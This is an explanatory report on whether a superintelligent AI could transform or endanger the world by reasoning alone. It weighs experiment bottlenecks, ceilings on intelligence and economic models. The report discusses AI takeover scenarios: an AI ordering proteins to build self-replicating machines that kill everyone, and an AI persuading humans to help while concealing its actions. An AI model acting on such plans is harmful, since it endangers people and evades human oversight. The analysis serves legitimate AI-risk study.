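# Can Intelligence Alone Change the World? Diminishing Returns, Experiment and Action Without a Body

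## What the dispute is about

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task but is still bound by physical law. Researchers and writers disagree about how much such a system could achieve by thinking alone. Some expect it to invent new technology and use it to transform or endanger the world within days or weeks. Others expect its ideas to need years of laboratory work before they produce any result. A few doubt that a mind far above the human level would have much advantage over a brilliant human one.

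Much of the argument goes back to one thought experiment. A superintelligence has an internet connection but no hands. It designs a new technology by reasoning from what humans already know, orders the parts from ordinary commercial suppliers, and gets people to assemble them. The product lets it build better tools, and before long it no longer depends on human industry. The technology writer Kevin Kelly quoted and rejected one version in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium. In that version, the design takes a few hours and the delivery takes two days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, gave another version in 2022 as a lower bound on what such a system could do.

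### Three claims that people run together

The story can fail at several points, and its critics do not always say which one they mean. Some mean that more intelligence stops helping beyond a certain level, so the superintelligence's plans would be hardly better than those of a very clever human. Some mean that thought cannot supply facts that nobody has measured. David Krakauer, who studies complex systems, told Nautilus that ignorance is a shortage of data, and that a person who lacks the data to solve a problem will never solve it, however smart they are. Others mean that a mind without a body cannot act, whatever it knows.

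These claims are different, as an example shows. Suppose a great chef has to get a meal cooked in a stranger's kitchen and can only give instructions by telephone. Somebody who believes in a ceiling will say that the chef's talent barely matters, because a decent home cook could dictate nearly as good a meal. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu come close to this view of recipes in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), saying they know of none that dramatically improves people's enjoyment of food. A separate problem is that the chef lacks facts, such as that the oven runs hot or that one guest is allergic to nuts, and has to ask for them. A third is that the chef cannot physically do the cooking, even to stir a pot.

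One can accept the point about the oven and reject the other two. On that view, once somebody had reported on the oven, a great chef would get a much better dinner out of the same kitchen than a poor one would, and the chef's lack of hands would hardly matter because the person on the other end of the line has hands. Even the point about the oven is a little weaker than it looks, because a chef who hears that last week's cake burned on top and stayed raw in the middle may work out the problem without a thermometer. One of the main disputes is over how often old observations already contain the answer in this way.

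People combine the claims differently. Kelly saw nothing in the universe that would prevent a machine as smart as a human, and thought a smarter one was probable too. His objection in 2008 was about experiments. By 2017 he also questioned whether intelligence can expand without limit. He listed that idea and the idea that a superintelligence could then solve most human problems as two separate assumptions, and found no evidence for either (Kelly, 2017). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, agrees that experiments slow things down but gives little weight to the lack of a body. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he answers that an AI could take over existing robots, and that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

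Believers in the thought experiment also blur the claims. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) relays one of their favourite comparisons, in which a chimpanzee who climbs a tree may feel safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. This is a fair reason to distrust any list of things that a far more intelligent opponent cannot do, but it gives little reason to think that the opponent could do them by thought alone. People took generations to develop helicopters, building machines and watching them crash. The chimpanzee's surprise is relevant to whether there is a ceiling just above the chimpanzee's level, but it doesn't show how much testing the helicopter needed.

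### Intelligence, experiment and bottlenecks

To keep the claims apart, this report uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at finding good hypotheses and plans from given information. It doesn't include the information itself or the power to act. In the example of the chef, it covers the chef's skill but not the thermometer or the hands. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei's essay on the benefits that AI could bring, uses a broader sense, a general problem-solving ability that includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. Krakauer's own example, a Rubik's cube, illustrates the narrow sense. Somebody who turns a single face forever will never solve the cube, somebody who makes random turns eventually will, and an intelligent solver has rules that guarantee a solution within a fixed number of moves. The cube is a nearly pure test of this skill because everything the solver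 needs to know is visible, which is not true of a cancer.

People also disagree about what the word superintelligence means. In April 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, argued that Amodei expects too little from advanced AI to count as a believer. One commenter objected that the usual definitions don't mention effects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, requires only an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general domains. The post's author replied that the word stood for a bundle of beliefs, including that a vast difference in intelligence can very quickly get around what look like fundamental bottlenecks. But that belief is what the dispute is about, so a definition that includes it assumes the answer. It is better to use the word only for how well a system thinks and to argue separately about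 what follows.

An experiment, in the broad sense used here, is any action on the world, or measurement of it, that yields new information. A ten-year drug trial and a glance at an oven thermometer both count. A computer simulation of a cell does not, because it only works out the consequences of what its builders already knew or assumed.

The time and money it takes to find out whether a proposed answer is right vary widely, and this shapes how people work. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares software engineers with the engineers behind a space probe. Software engineers can change a program cheaply and see the result at once, so they release something that half works and then fix whatever is most broken. Space probe engineers get one launch, so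 they think for a long time beforehand and fit the probe with general-purpose instruments that let them run experiments they have not yet thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that thought can partly replace trial and error when trials are expensive. It is some evidence, although space engineers also rely on decades of ground tests and on data from earlier probes.

The remaining terms come from economics. The marginal return to an input is how much more gets done when you add a little of that input and keep everything else fixed. Amodei illustrates the idea with an air force, which needs both pilots and planes. Suppose that each flight takes one of each. If there are 100 planes and 60 pilots, one more pilot allows one more flight, but once there are 100 pilots, another adds nothing. The planes are then the bottleneck, the scarce part that limits the whole however much the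 other parts improve. Amodei proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

Real cases are seldom so abrupt. More often returns diminish, which means that each further unit of an input adds less than the one before. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives the idea an exact form. He models research as a large set of tasks, some of which machines perform and some of which people perform, where weak output at one task holds back the rest. Let Ż be the rate of progress, M the productivity of the machines at the tasks they perform, and s the machines' share of research spending. If the laboratory divides its budget in the best way, then for a small improvement in the machines

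d log Ż / d log M = s.

So if machines take 30 per cent of the budget, making them 1 per cent better speeds up progress by about 0.3 per cent. As the machines improve, the best budget spends more on the tasks that people still do, because those tasks now limit progress. The machines' share, s, falls, and the next improvement speeds up progress by less. Letting machines take over more tasks raises the return again. Whether AI transforms a field therefore depends heavily on how many of its tasks AI can do, including those at a laboratory bench.

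This argument doesn't require intelligence to have a ceiling. If there are only a hundred planes, a hundred-and-first pilot adds little, even if that pilot is the best in the country. The two ideas are easy to confuse because both predict the same flattening curve. In Kording and Marinescu's model of "intelligence saturation", the curve flattens because the supply of physical inputs is fixed, although the term suggests a limit on minds. In a car factory, for example, smarter controllers raise output and reduce scrap until the line reaches its mechanical limits. The result depends on their assumption that physical and intellectual work are complements, so that neither can easily replace the other. They say that if the two were good substitutes, more AI could keep raising output even with physical production fixed. The difference between a physical shortage and a ceiling on intelligence matters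 in practice. Building more planes ends a shortage of planes, and a superintelligence might help build them, but a true ceiling on intelligence would stay where it was.

### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) groups experts' worries into two broad paths: humans turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon, or they lose control of it. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. The concern is about later, stronger systems, and how dangerous those would be depends partly on how much they could achieve by thinking alone.

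The dispute is most obviously about speed. If existing data are enough to design a decisive new technology, a dangerous AI could acquire one in roughly the time it takes to work out the design and receive a delivery. If the design requires a long series of tests on living cells or new machines, each depending on the last, the AI will need at least as long as the tests take, however fast it thinks.

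The need for experiments also affects how much warning people would get of a harmful project. Suppliers receive orders, laboratory staff see odd requests, and prototypes fail where somebody may notice, so a project that needs hundreds of experiments gives people many chances to catch it. An attack on computer systems needs testing too, but the attacker can test it quickly and privately on other computers. Even if biology does move slowly, we can infer very little from that about how much warning a cyberattack would give.

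It is also unclear whether a catastrophe would need new technology. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes how he and his three-person team set aside speculative inventions such as nanotechnology and asked how an AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. The team judged that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors. It thought extinction was possible, though extremely hard to bring about, through engineered pandemics or the mass production of very potent greenhouse gases. An AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade humans to help while concealing its actions, and keep running after society had collapsed.

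Only the pandemic route requires much new science. The other difficulties are control, persuasion and persistence. The team also counted only the death of every human being, so a nuclear war that left scattered survivors did not qualify. A catastrophe on that scale would be much easier for an AI to cause. Kelly ended his 2008 essay by telling readers that they could relax, because thinking alone does not produce discoveries. Even if he is right about discoveries, his reassurance applies only to dangers that require a new one.

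### Four positions

Kelly argues that knowledge of how the world works comes largely from experiments, and that the time they take would limit how fast even a superintelligence could make discoveries. Others argue that intelligence has an optimum, just as a ball can only be so round, and that a mind already close to it would gain little from further improvement. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a much stronger mind would learn so much more from existing data, and design so much better tests, that the need for experiments would slow it far less than people suppose. Amodei argues that intelligence is very powerful but is limited by other factors, such as scarce data and the speed of living cells, and that it can get around many of these limits, but only over time.

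Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to Amodei than their reputations suggest. They grant that even a civilisation of brilliant, very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, and he grants that intelligence can shorten the wait. They disagree about how much delay remains once a very capable mind has done everything it can to reduce it, and nobody has measured that.

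## The case that new knowledge needs experiment

The idea that thought needs experiment is about four centuries older than the argument over AI. In *Novum Organum* (1620), the English philosopher Francis Bacon attacked scholars who tried to deduce the workings of nature from a few general principles. He thought nature was many times subtler than argument, so a chain of reasoning could look flawless and still be wrong about nature. He compared these scholars to spiders, which spin webs out of their own bodies, and people who only collected observations to ants. He preferred the bee, which gathers material from flowers and then digests it.

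Bacon hoped that carefully collecting and sorting observations would lead more or less methodically to general laws. Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher of science, thought that no method leads from data to theories. He argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that scientists guess, then try hard to prove the guess wrong. His reason was logical. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it, so a theory that has survived every test so far is still a guess.

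On this view, a superintelligence would guess very well but would still need experiments to find out whether it was right. Suppose that two explanations of why a drug shrinks a tumour both fit every published measurement, and disagree only about what happens in a tissue that nobody has sampled. A superintelligence might think of both explanations in a minute and see which tissue to sample, but it would not know what the sample would contain. It could bet on the simpler explanation, which is often sensible, but biology has many mechanisms that nobody would have picked for their simplicity.

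However, the deciding observation does not logically have to be new, because a measurement in a forgotten notebook refutes a theory just as well as one made tomorrow.

### Kelly's "Thinkism"

Kelly's 2008 essay on The Technium applies the argument to AI. He coined "thinkism" for the belief that a problem can be solved just by thinking about it smartly enough, and he blamed the belief on confusing intelligence with work. He found it in an essay by a superintelligence enthusiast, who wrote that even humans could probably overcome certain difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think about them. Kelly argued that thinking is only part of science, perhaps a small part, and that the rest is building things, running experiments and failing.

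He argues that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about all the scientific literature, so thought alone will not cure cancer or explain ageing. He adds that no AI could review past nuclear experiments and produce a working fusion reactor in a day, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

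The collider is his best case. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, but despite having 48 years to think about it, physicists did not know that it existed until the Large Hadron Collider produced some. Even here, "nothing new" is a little harsh, since the builders knew from the theorists' work what to look for. Fusion is a weaker case because physicists already know the basic laws involved. Much of the difficulty lies in calculating how a very hot plasma behaves and in building a machine that can hold it. More intelligence could plausibly help a great deal with the calculation.

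Kelly's example of ageing partly counts against his argument. He says no amount of thinking will discover how telomeres, the protective caps on the ends of chromosomes, "fall off". In 1971 the Soviet biologist Alexei Olovnikov reasoned from published work on how cells copy DNA that the copying machinery must miss a little at the end of each strand. Chromosomes would therefore get shorter whenever a cell divided, which might explain why human cells in a dish eventually stop dividing. He was largely right. Researchers did not measure the shortening in human cells until 1990, so Kelly could fairly reply that nobody knew it before then. But Olovnikov got the idea by thinking about other people's experiments, which Kelly says will not work.

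Kelly anticipated the suggestion that an AI could do its experiments inside a computer. He expected people to simulate atoms and cells one day, and to run the simulations much faster than life. But somebody would still have to check the simulated cell against a real one, at the speed of the real one. If a simulated drug damages the liver after five simulated years, it takes five years to find out whether a real liver is damaged too. A reader of The Technium objected that biologists and astrophysicists already use detailed digital copies of parts of the world, and that experimenting on such a model is itself a kind of thinking.

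The reader has a point about things people have already observed for a long time. Meteorologists can test a new weather model against decades of recorded weather without waiting for more, and a model of human ageing could likewise be tested against the records of people whom doctors have followed since the 1940s. But no such records exist for a molecule that nobody has ever made, and the thought experiment about mail-order proteins requires new molecules.

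Kelly has no doubt that a superintelligence would accelerate science. He hopes it would do so significantly and expects it to ask questions that no human would, but he rules out discoveries within a day or even a year of its arrival. Most experiments on living things do take days, months or years. He makes a much stronger claim when he insists that no intelligence could work out how the body functions by reading. To support that, he would need to show that the answers aren't already scattered through the literature, and he only asserts that we have too little data.

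### The slow history of invention

Kelly does not say how long the delay would be. Nikita Sokolsky tried to estimate it in *Contra EY*, a 2022 LessWrong post replying to Yudkowsky (the "EY" of the title). In Yudkowsky's version of the story, the proteins form a tiny factory, which builds self-replicating machines that kill everyone. Sokolsky pointed out that the AI would have to get several unprecedented designs right without trial and error. He then asked how long people have taken to develop new technology.

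Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in only 143 days, and Moderna made the first batch of its Covid vaccine only 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus. But both companies could draw on decades of earlier work. Sokolsky finds much longer delays when inventors had little to build on. The Wright brothers needed 4 years to build a successful aeroplane, and by his count another 23 passed before anybody mass-produced one. Submarines took 63 years to get from a proof of concept in 1800 to the Hunley, which could sink a warship. The atomic bomb came 40 years after Einstein's theory of relativity, and a mass-produced mRNA vaccine came 36 years after the first synthesis of mRNA in 1984. Sokolsky concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human workers, and he expects it to remove humanity afterwards.

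A reply under *Contra EY* argues that submarines advanced slowly because few people felt much need for them, and that other inventions had to wait for better materials or for more people to work on them. History mostly supports this. Robert Fulton built the 1800 submarine in France, and neither the French nor the British navy adopted it. Katalin Karikó, whose work made mRNA vaccines possible, spent years failing to get grants. Both projects were short of money and attention, which an AI that could persuade or pay people might obtain sooner.

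The aeroplane figure is wrong. Factories built tens of thousands of aircraft during the First World War, which ended 15 years after the Wrights' first flight. The Wrights' work is much better evidence for Sokolsky. Their early gliders produced far less lift than published figures predicted, so in late 1901 they built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 model wings in it. They could hardly have done without that experiment, but it took only about two months. Even if we add three seasons of glider flights, all the testing fits inside the first 4 of his 27 years.

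Relativity is an odd starting point for timing the development of the atomic bomb, because physicists could not have designed the weapon before they knew about nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered by experiment at the end of 1938. The bombing of Hiroshima followed less than seven years later. So most of the 40 years were spent waiting for an experimental result, as Sokolsky's argument requires. But Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had almost certainly split some uranium in 1934 by bombarding it with neutrons, and had misinterpreted the results. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that same year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone pursued the idea. Someone who interpreted the 1934 results correctly could have saved about four years, but probably not the three decades before them.

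These histories give no reason to settle on 30 years. The delays they record came from neglect, poverty and bad luck as well as testing, and some of the other figures measure something different. Sokolsky's 30 years for digital photography is the time it took to beat film on cost and quality. A machine that needs one working device doesn't have to wait for it to become cheap. Replacing human industry would take more than one device, but that is a separate problem of factories and supply chains.

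His contrast between fast and slow projects still holds despite all this. An engineer working from a mature science may need months, while a pioneer may need decades. The same reply argues that an AI arriving in 1760 would have had to do many experiments to learn the basics of physics, whereas one arriving now can take atoms for granted. It is hard to say whether building tiny protein factories would be more like building the P-80 or the Wrights' first aeroplane. Another commenter agreed that the AI would need plenty of trial and error, but doubted that it would be as slow as humans unless it had to work in secret.

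### Filling the space between facts

By 2026 AI systems were strong enough for sceptics to argue from what those systems had and had not changed. The investor Clifford Sosin did so in his essay *Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That*, which the economics writer Noah Smith quotes at length on his blog Noahpinion. Sosin thinks that superintelligence has already arrived and turned out to be "kind of incremental". He suggests that anyone who doubts this talk for an hour to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and then to their ten smartest friends. Outdoing those friends in conversation is much easier than beating the best human experts at nearly everything, so the modest results so far are little evidence of what a system that could beat those experts would achieve.

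Sosin argues that people know only a sparse set of facts about the world, and reasoning fills the gaps between them. It does this extremely well in coding, mathematics and most administrative work, where new answers follow smoothly from known facts and are easy to check. Sébastien summarises the other half of Sosin's argument in *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, writing that reasoning cannot replace tests in biology, materials, economies and ecosystems. A smarter reasoner fills the gaps faster, Sosin writes, "but it doesn't produce new facts".

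Suppose a surveyor has measured the height of a hillside at ten points. If the slope is smooth, a good mathematician can use those measurements to draw the rest of the hill quite accurately. But if the ground is full of potholes, even a better mathematician can't work out from the measurements where the ones between the points are.

"Filling the space" can include a great deal. Noah Smith notes in Noahpinion that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. This required no new measurements. Sosin could rightly say that the answer was implicit in facts mathematicians already had, but they had not known it. It is also hard to tell in advance which ground is smooth. Protein structure looked very rough until AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's prediction program, learned to infer shapes from those that laboratories had already measured. Smith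 suspects that many systems, like human language, have regularities that are too complicated for a person to state but that an AI can learn.

The argument also exists in a mathematical form. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher who picks hypotheses from a pool and tests them one at a time. A fraction r of the pool is productive. The researcher's intelligence, β, lies between 0 and 1. With probability β the researcher picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise picks at random. The chance of choosing a productive one is therefore

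π(β) = β + (1 − β)r.

Each test takes the same time whoever chose it, so a smarter researcher's advantage in speed is the ratio of the two researchers' chances of choosing a productive hypothesis. If one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, an ordinary researcher, with β = 0.1, chooses a productive one 10.9 per cent of the time, and a perfect researcher, with β = 1, is about nine times as fast. If half the hypotheses are productive, the perfect researcher is only 1.8 times as fast. The perfect researcher's advantage never exceeds ten times, however few hypotheses are productive.

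Suppose that a discovery takes 20 productive tests in a row and each test lasts a month. If one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, the ordinary researcher needs about 15 years and the perfect one needs 20 months. If each test lasts an hour, the perfect researcher finishes within a day. Test length had a similar effect in Luuk's simulations, where a perfect chooser took 902 units of time to finish when each test lasted 100 units and 9.4 when each lasted one.

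The limit of ten deserves little weight because it comes from setting the ordinary researcher's intelligence at 0.1. Luuk also assumes that intelligence cannot shorten a test, so the model is not evidence for that claim, which Yudkowsky and Soares would reject. But the arithmetic shows that a researcher can be many times faster than today's scientists and still take years.

### A strong claim and a weak one

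Kelly and Sosin sometimes write as if nobody could discover anything without new data. This is false in mathematics, and Olovnikov's work on telomeres makes it doubtful in biology. One could defend the claim by saying that he had only a conjecture until somebody measured the shortening. Popper might have agreed, but this defense makes the claim much less useful for judging danger. An AI that wants to build something doesn't have to convince scientists first. It can act on a conjecture that is probably right, and the attempt will serve as the test.

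The weak claim that most important discoveries have to wait for some new data is much easier to defend. The Higgs boson, nuclear fission and the Wrights' wings all fit it. But we can't tell from it how long the wait will be. In the story that Kelly quoted, the proteins arrive two days after the AI orders them. If the first batch fails, the AI learns something and orders another, and fifty rounds take a hundred days. If each round instead requires watching a mouse grow old, which takes about two years, fifty rounds take a century.

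## The case that intelligence itself has a ceiling

A superintelligence could avoid most of those fifty rounds if it guessed much better than people do, but François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, gave a reason to doubt that it would. In a series of posts in March 2026, quoted by Noahpinion, he objected to treating intelligence as something that can increase without limit and to talk of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote. He thought raising it was more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly a sphere, more polishing hardly changes it.

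Kelly and Sosin argue that thinking cannot supply missing facts, while Chollet argues that better reasoning soon adds little even when the facts are fixed. The idea of a ratio comes from his earlier work. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. By this definition, if two beginners reach the same standard at chess, one after ten hours of practice and the other after a hundred, the quicker learner is more intelligent.

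A ratio of this kind can have a maximum. A bright ten-year-old can learn never to lose at noughts and crosses, and a superintelligence could do no better than draw with that child. More generally, any reasoner can infer only so much from a fixed set of observations. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a reply to Chollet, takes the ideal to be Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every explanation a computer program could express and gives more weight to shorter programs. No real computer can carry it out in full, so nobody can measure how far the smartest people fall short of it.

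Steam engines also have a conversion ratio with a maximum, because physics limits how much of a fire's heat can become useful work. James Watt's engines converted a few per cent, and the best gas-fired power stations now convert about 60. The existence of a limit therefore did not show that Watt's engines were close to it. Chollet likewise needs a reason to think that clever people are close to the limit of intelligence.

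### How close people are to the limit

Towell offers evidence on Chollet's behalf. People score about 85 per cent on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. That is impressive with so little to go on, but a test on which people already score near the maximum can't show how much better a mind could get. OpenAI's o3 model reached a similar score in December 2024. It had trained on hundreds of the puzzles and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on each new one, so by Chollet's definition it was much less intelligent than the people it matched.

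Noah Smith had raised a similar idea a year before Chollet's posts. He wrote in Noahpinion that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao will sound like a fairly smart normal person on where to get lunch. Smith suggested that people may already be close to the theoretical maximum at drawing patterns from sparse data and turning them into judgement. This is easier to believe about choosing lunch, where there isn't much to work out, than about designing a protein.

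Some also argue from evolution that the ceiling is close to human intelligence. Human success depends so heavily on intelligence, they say, that natural selection must have kept increasing it until further increases gave no net advantage. However, the advantage may have run out because of biological constraints that don't apply to a data centre: the brain uses about a fifth of a resting person's energy, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis.

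The wide range of human ability is evidence against a nearby ceiling. Human brains are all roughly the same size and run on about 20 watts, yet a few people produce mathematics that almost nobody else could. If modest differences between similar brains matter so much, a typical brain is probably far from the best possible design. Chollet can accept this, because he grants that even smart people are not quite at the bound. But if the very best were almost there, we might expect them to be about equally good, as expert players of noughts and crosses are, and mathematicians don't seem to be. The AI model that disproved the Jacobian conjecture also outdid the best mathematicians, although this may have been due more to its speed and memory than to a better conversion ratio.

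Towell makes a more abstract objection based on the no free lunch theorem, under which no method is best at all possible problems. Towell infers that a mind evolution shaped for tracking rivals and making tools should be poor at something else. The theorem supports this less than it seems to, because it averages over every conceivable problem, including those in worlds with no pattern at all, and real problems are much less varied.

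### What a little more accuracy buys

The argument for diminishing returns is clearest in prediction. Suppose somebody bets £100 at even odds on each of eight tennis matches. Random guessing gets four right on average and breaks even. Someone who is right 75 per cent of the time makes half as many errors, so on average they get six right and make £400. Halving the errors again, to reach 87.5 per cent, means seven right and £600. A third halving would bring the average profit to £700, and perfect foresight would bring it to £800. Each halving adds half as much profit as the one before, and a person who gets seven right already makes three quarters of the maximum.

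The result changes if the bettor can reinvest the winnings. Suppose the bettor starts with £100 and stakes a fixed fraction of the current total each time. If the chance of being right is p, the money grows fastest in the long run when that fraction is 2p − 1, which is half the money at 75 per cent, three quarters at 87.5 per cent and all of it at 100 per cent. After eight matches, a bettor with six right has £285, one with seven right has £1,257 and one with eight right has £25,600. The last improvement now adds far more than the earlier ones put together. No bookmaker would take such bets for long, but businesses and armies also use what they win in their next attempt.

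Long plans reward accuracy too. If a plan has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each step independently works 99 per cent of the time, the whole plan works with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance of success is about 0.90, so an improvement of less than one percentage point per step has more than doubled it. Cutting errors tenfold again raises it only to 0.99, so returns do diminish for a plan of fixed length. But a more reliable planner can attempt longer plans. The plan length that gives an even chance of success rises from 69 steps at 99 per cent per step to about 690 at 99.9 per cent.

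These figures assume that nobody can spot a failed step and repeat it. If the planner can retry each failed step once, a reliability of 99 per cent per step completes all 100 steps 99 times out of 100. The final gains in accuracy are therefore worth most to a planner that can't check its work along the way. An AI would be in that position if its tests took years, or if testing would expose it.

Whether returns diminish can also depend on the units, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on how fast AI might improve itself. As a system's accuracy approaches 100 per cent, the average time between its mistakes grows towards infinity, so progress that levels off on a plot of accuracy looks explosive on a plot of the time between mistakes. Similarly, every 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent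 by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds.

Ord does not conclude that intelligence is unlimited. A system that never made a mistake at routine office work might still learn slowly or lack creativity. Brock (2026) goes further in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, arguing that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. If he is right, an IQ of 10,000 and the claim that people have 95 per cent of possible intelligence are both meaningless. It would be safer to ask what a better reasoner could achieve in a particular field.

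### Limits of other kinds

How much reasoning helps does seem to vary a great deal between fields. Like Sosin, Heylighen (2026) thinks that reasoning achieves far more in coding and mathematics than in markets and ecosystems. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, he argues that additional reasoning about markets and ecosystems soon stops helping, because reliable information is limited and unforeseen events keep upsetting the predictions. Crime statistics, for instance, can show roughly where and when crime is likely, but not which person will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has data on what everyone is feeling from minute to minute.

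Part of this ceiling comes from limits in the data, so better measurement would raise it. For example, a police force that tracked everybody's phone would predict more crimes. Some error would remain whatever anyone measured, but Heylighen doesn't estimate how much. He also cites early results in which AI agents did worse than people at open-ended research, even with plenty of computing power. Those results are evidence about the agents and don't show that the people had reached a limit.

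Heylighen also argues that no agent could ever finish planning how to remove every obstacle to its goal. An AI that tried would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs, nesting birds and endless other things. The remedies also interact, since replacing wood with metal gets rid of the termites but introduces rust. He concludes that even a computer made of every particle in the universe could not search all the options.

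This is true, but an agent doesn't have to list every obstacle. Chess has more possible games than there are atoms in the observable universe, and chess programs beat the best humans by examining a tiny, well-chosen fraction of them. In a conflict, an AI would only have to plan better than its human opponents, who can't list every obstacle either.

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that a self-improving AI might hit, only one of which is a limit on intelligence itself. He writes that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments, could lose a game stacked against it, and might be unable to predict some chaotic systems. The other five ceilings could easily stop the AI from improving before it reached that point. It might have the best possible algorithms but only one star to power them. Silicon chips might reach their limit far below what physics allows, and neural networks might make poor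 use of the chips. Training data might lack information about many skills, especially those that people can't put into words. Flaws in the AI that began the process might also halt it early.

A new kind of chip or a new source of data could raise several of these ceilings, although perhaps slowly. Any of them could be well above the human level. Ord's list is therefore a good reason not to think a self-improving AI would be omniscient, but little reason to expect that people could easily outwit it.

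Ord separates these ceilings from limits on speed. Each round of self-improvement takes some minimum time, which might be seconds for rewriting the software around a model, months for training a better one and decades for developing a new way to make chips. The quick improvements will probably run out unless the slow ones continue. He thinks growth could then settle into a fast but steady exponential before it levels off, so an AI might take a long time to reach a distant ceiling.

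### What a machine could do without better judgement

Even if Chollet is right that the best human reasoning is nearly as good as reasoning can be, a mind whose conversion ratio is no better than ours could achieve far more if it had more data, more time or more copies of itself. A power station at maximum efficiency can likewise generate twice as much electricity by burning twice as much gas.

Chollet grants that machines will have advantages such as faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but replies that people can get most of these from external tools. Towell thinks this reply is Chollet's weakest point. A person can store 500 variables in a notebook but can consider only about seven at once, and so will miss a pattern that appears only when all 500 are seen together. Towell's example is AlphaFold, which considers the interactions among all of a protein's parts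 together. Biologists had failed for decades to do this reliably, even with supercomputers.

Chollet could call AlphaFold an external tool, since people built it and people use it. But if a tool can be that powerful, human judgement no longer limits what people and the tool can do together. An AI trying to harm people could use the same tool. We would then learn something from his argument about the nature of intelligence, but very little about how dangerous an AI could be.

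Yudkowsky and Soares make a rough estimate of the advantage in speed in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another online supplement to their book. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike, a machine could think

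10⁹ / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

times as fast as a person. It would get through a year of thought in about 53 minutes. They present this as an illustration of what physics permits, and they leave out the computation that a neuron needs to decide whether to fire. They would be surprised if that required well over a thousand steps in series. The estimate doesn't tell us how soon anyone could build such a machine, or how much computing it would need. It does suggest that a ceiling on the quality of thought would leave plenty of room for speed.

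AI workers can also be copied. Smith points out in Noahpinion that the supply of human minds depends on the birth rate, whereas a company that wants more AI workers can build another data centre. When a reader objected that nobody goes on building machinery for ever, Smith agreed, and said that each person would end up with much more of it. A thousand copies of a good chemist would be very useful for searching the literature or planning a thousand separate experiments, but they may still be no better than one at a problem that needs an exceptional idea.

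Smith's next reply concerns tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people use but have not written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that are so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith argues that nobody, even at Zeiss, knows how the company does it, because each employee knows a different set of small tricks. He imagines a factory that records its workers with cameras and sensors, so that an AI can combine what they all do and suggest improvements. The AI would need to handle far more data than a person can, but it wouldn't need to reason better. The plan would still require experiments, many of which Smith expects to fail, and somebody would have to install the sensors. The same reader thought the idea was speculative.

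Smith calls regularities "cloud laws" if an AI can learn them but no person could state them, as with those of language. He wonders whether turbulence, plasma and economies follow such laws too. If they do, a group of people with ordinary computers could not match an AI, because each person would have to simplify what they knew before telling the others. A reader replied that engineers already control many systems they don't fully understand, using simple devices that correct each deviation as it appears, and that AI had so far brought only marginal gains in controlling fusion reactors. Language is strong evidence that some cloud laws exist, but there is much less evidence that they govern what a dangerous AI would most need to control.

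Yudkowsky and Soares add that even small advantages can be decisive, and they mention the Spanish conquistadors. The Spaniards who conquered Mexico were no more intelligent than the Aztecs. They had steel, horses, tens of thousands of local allies, and the help of a smallpox epidemic that had nothing to do with Spanish cleverness. The conquest is poor evidence that intelligence wins wars, but it does show that one side can defeat another without being more intelligent.

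## The case that a stronger mind needs far fewer experiments

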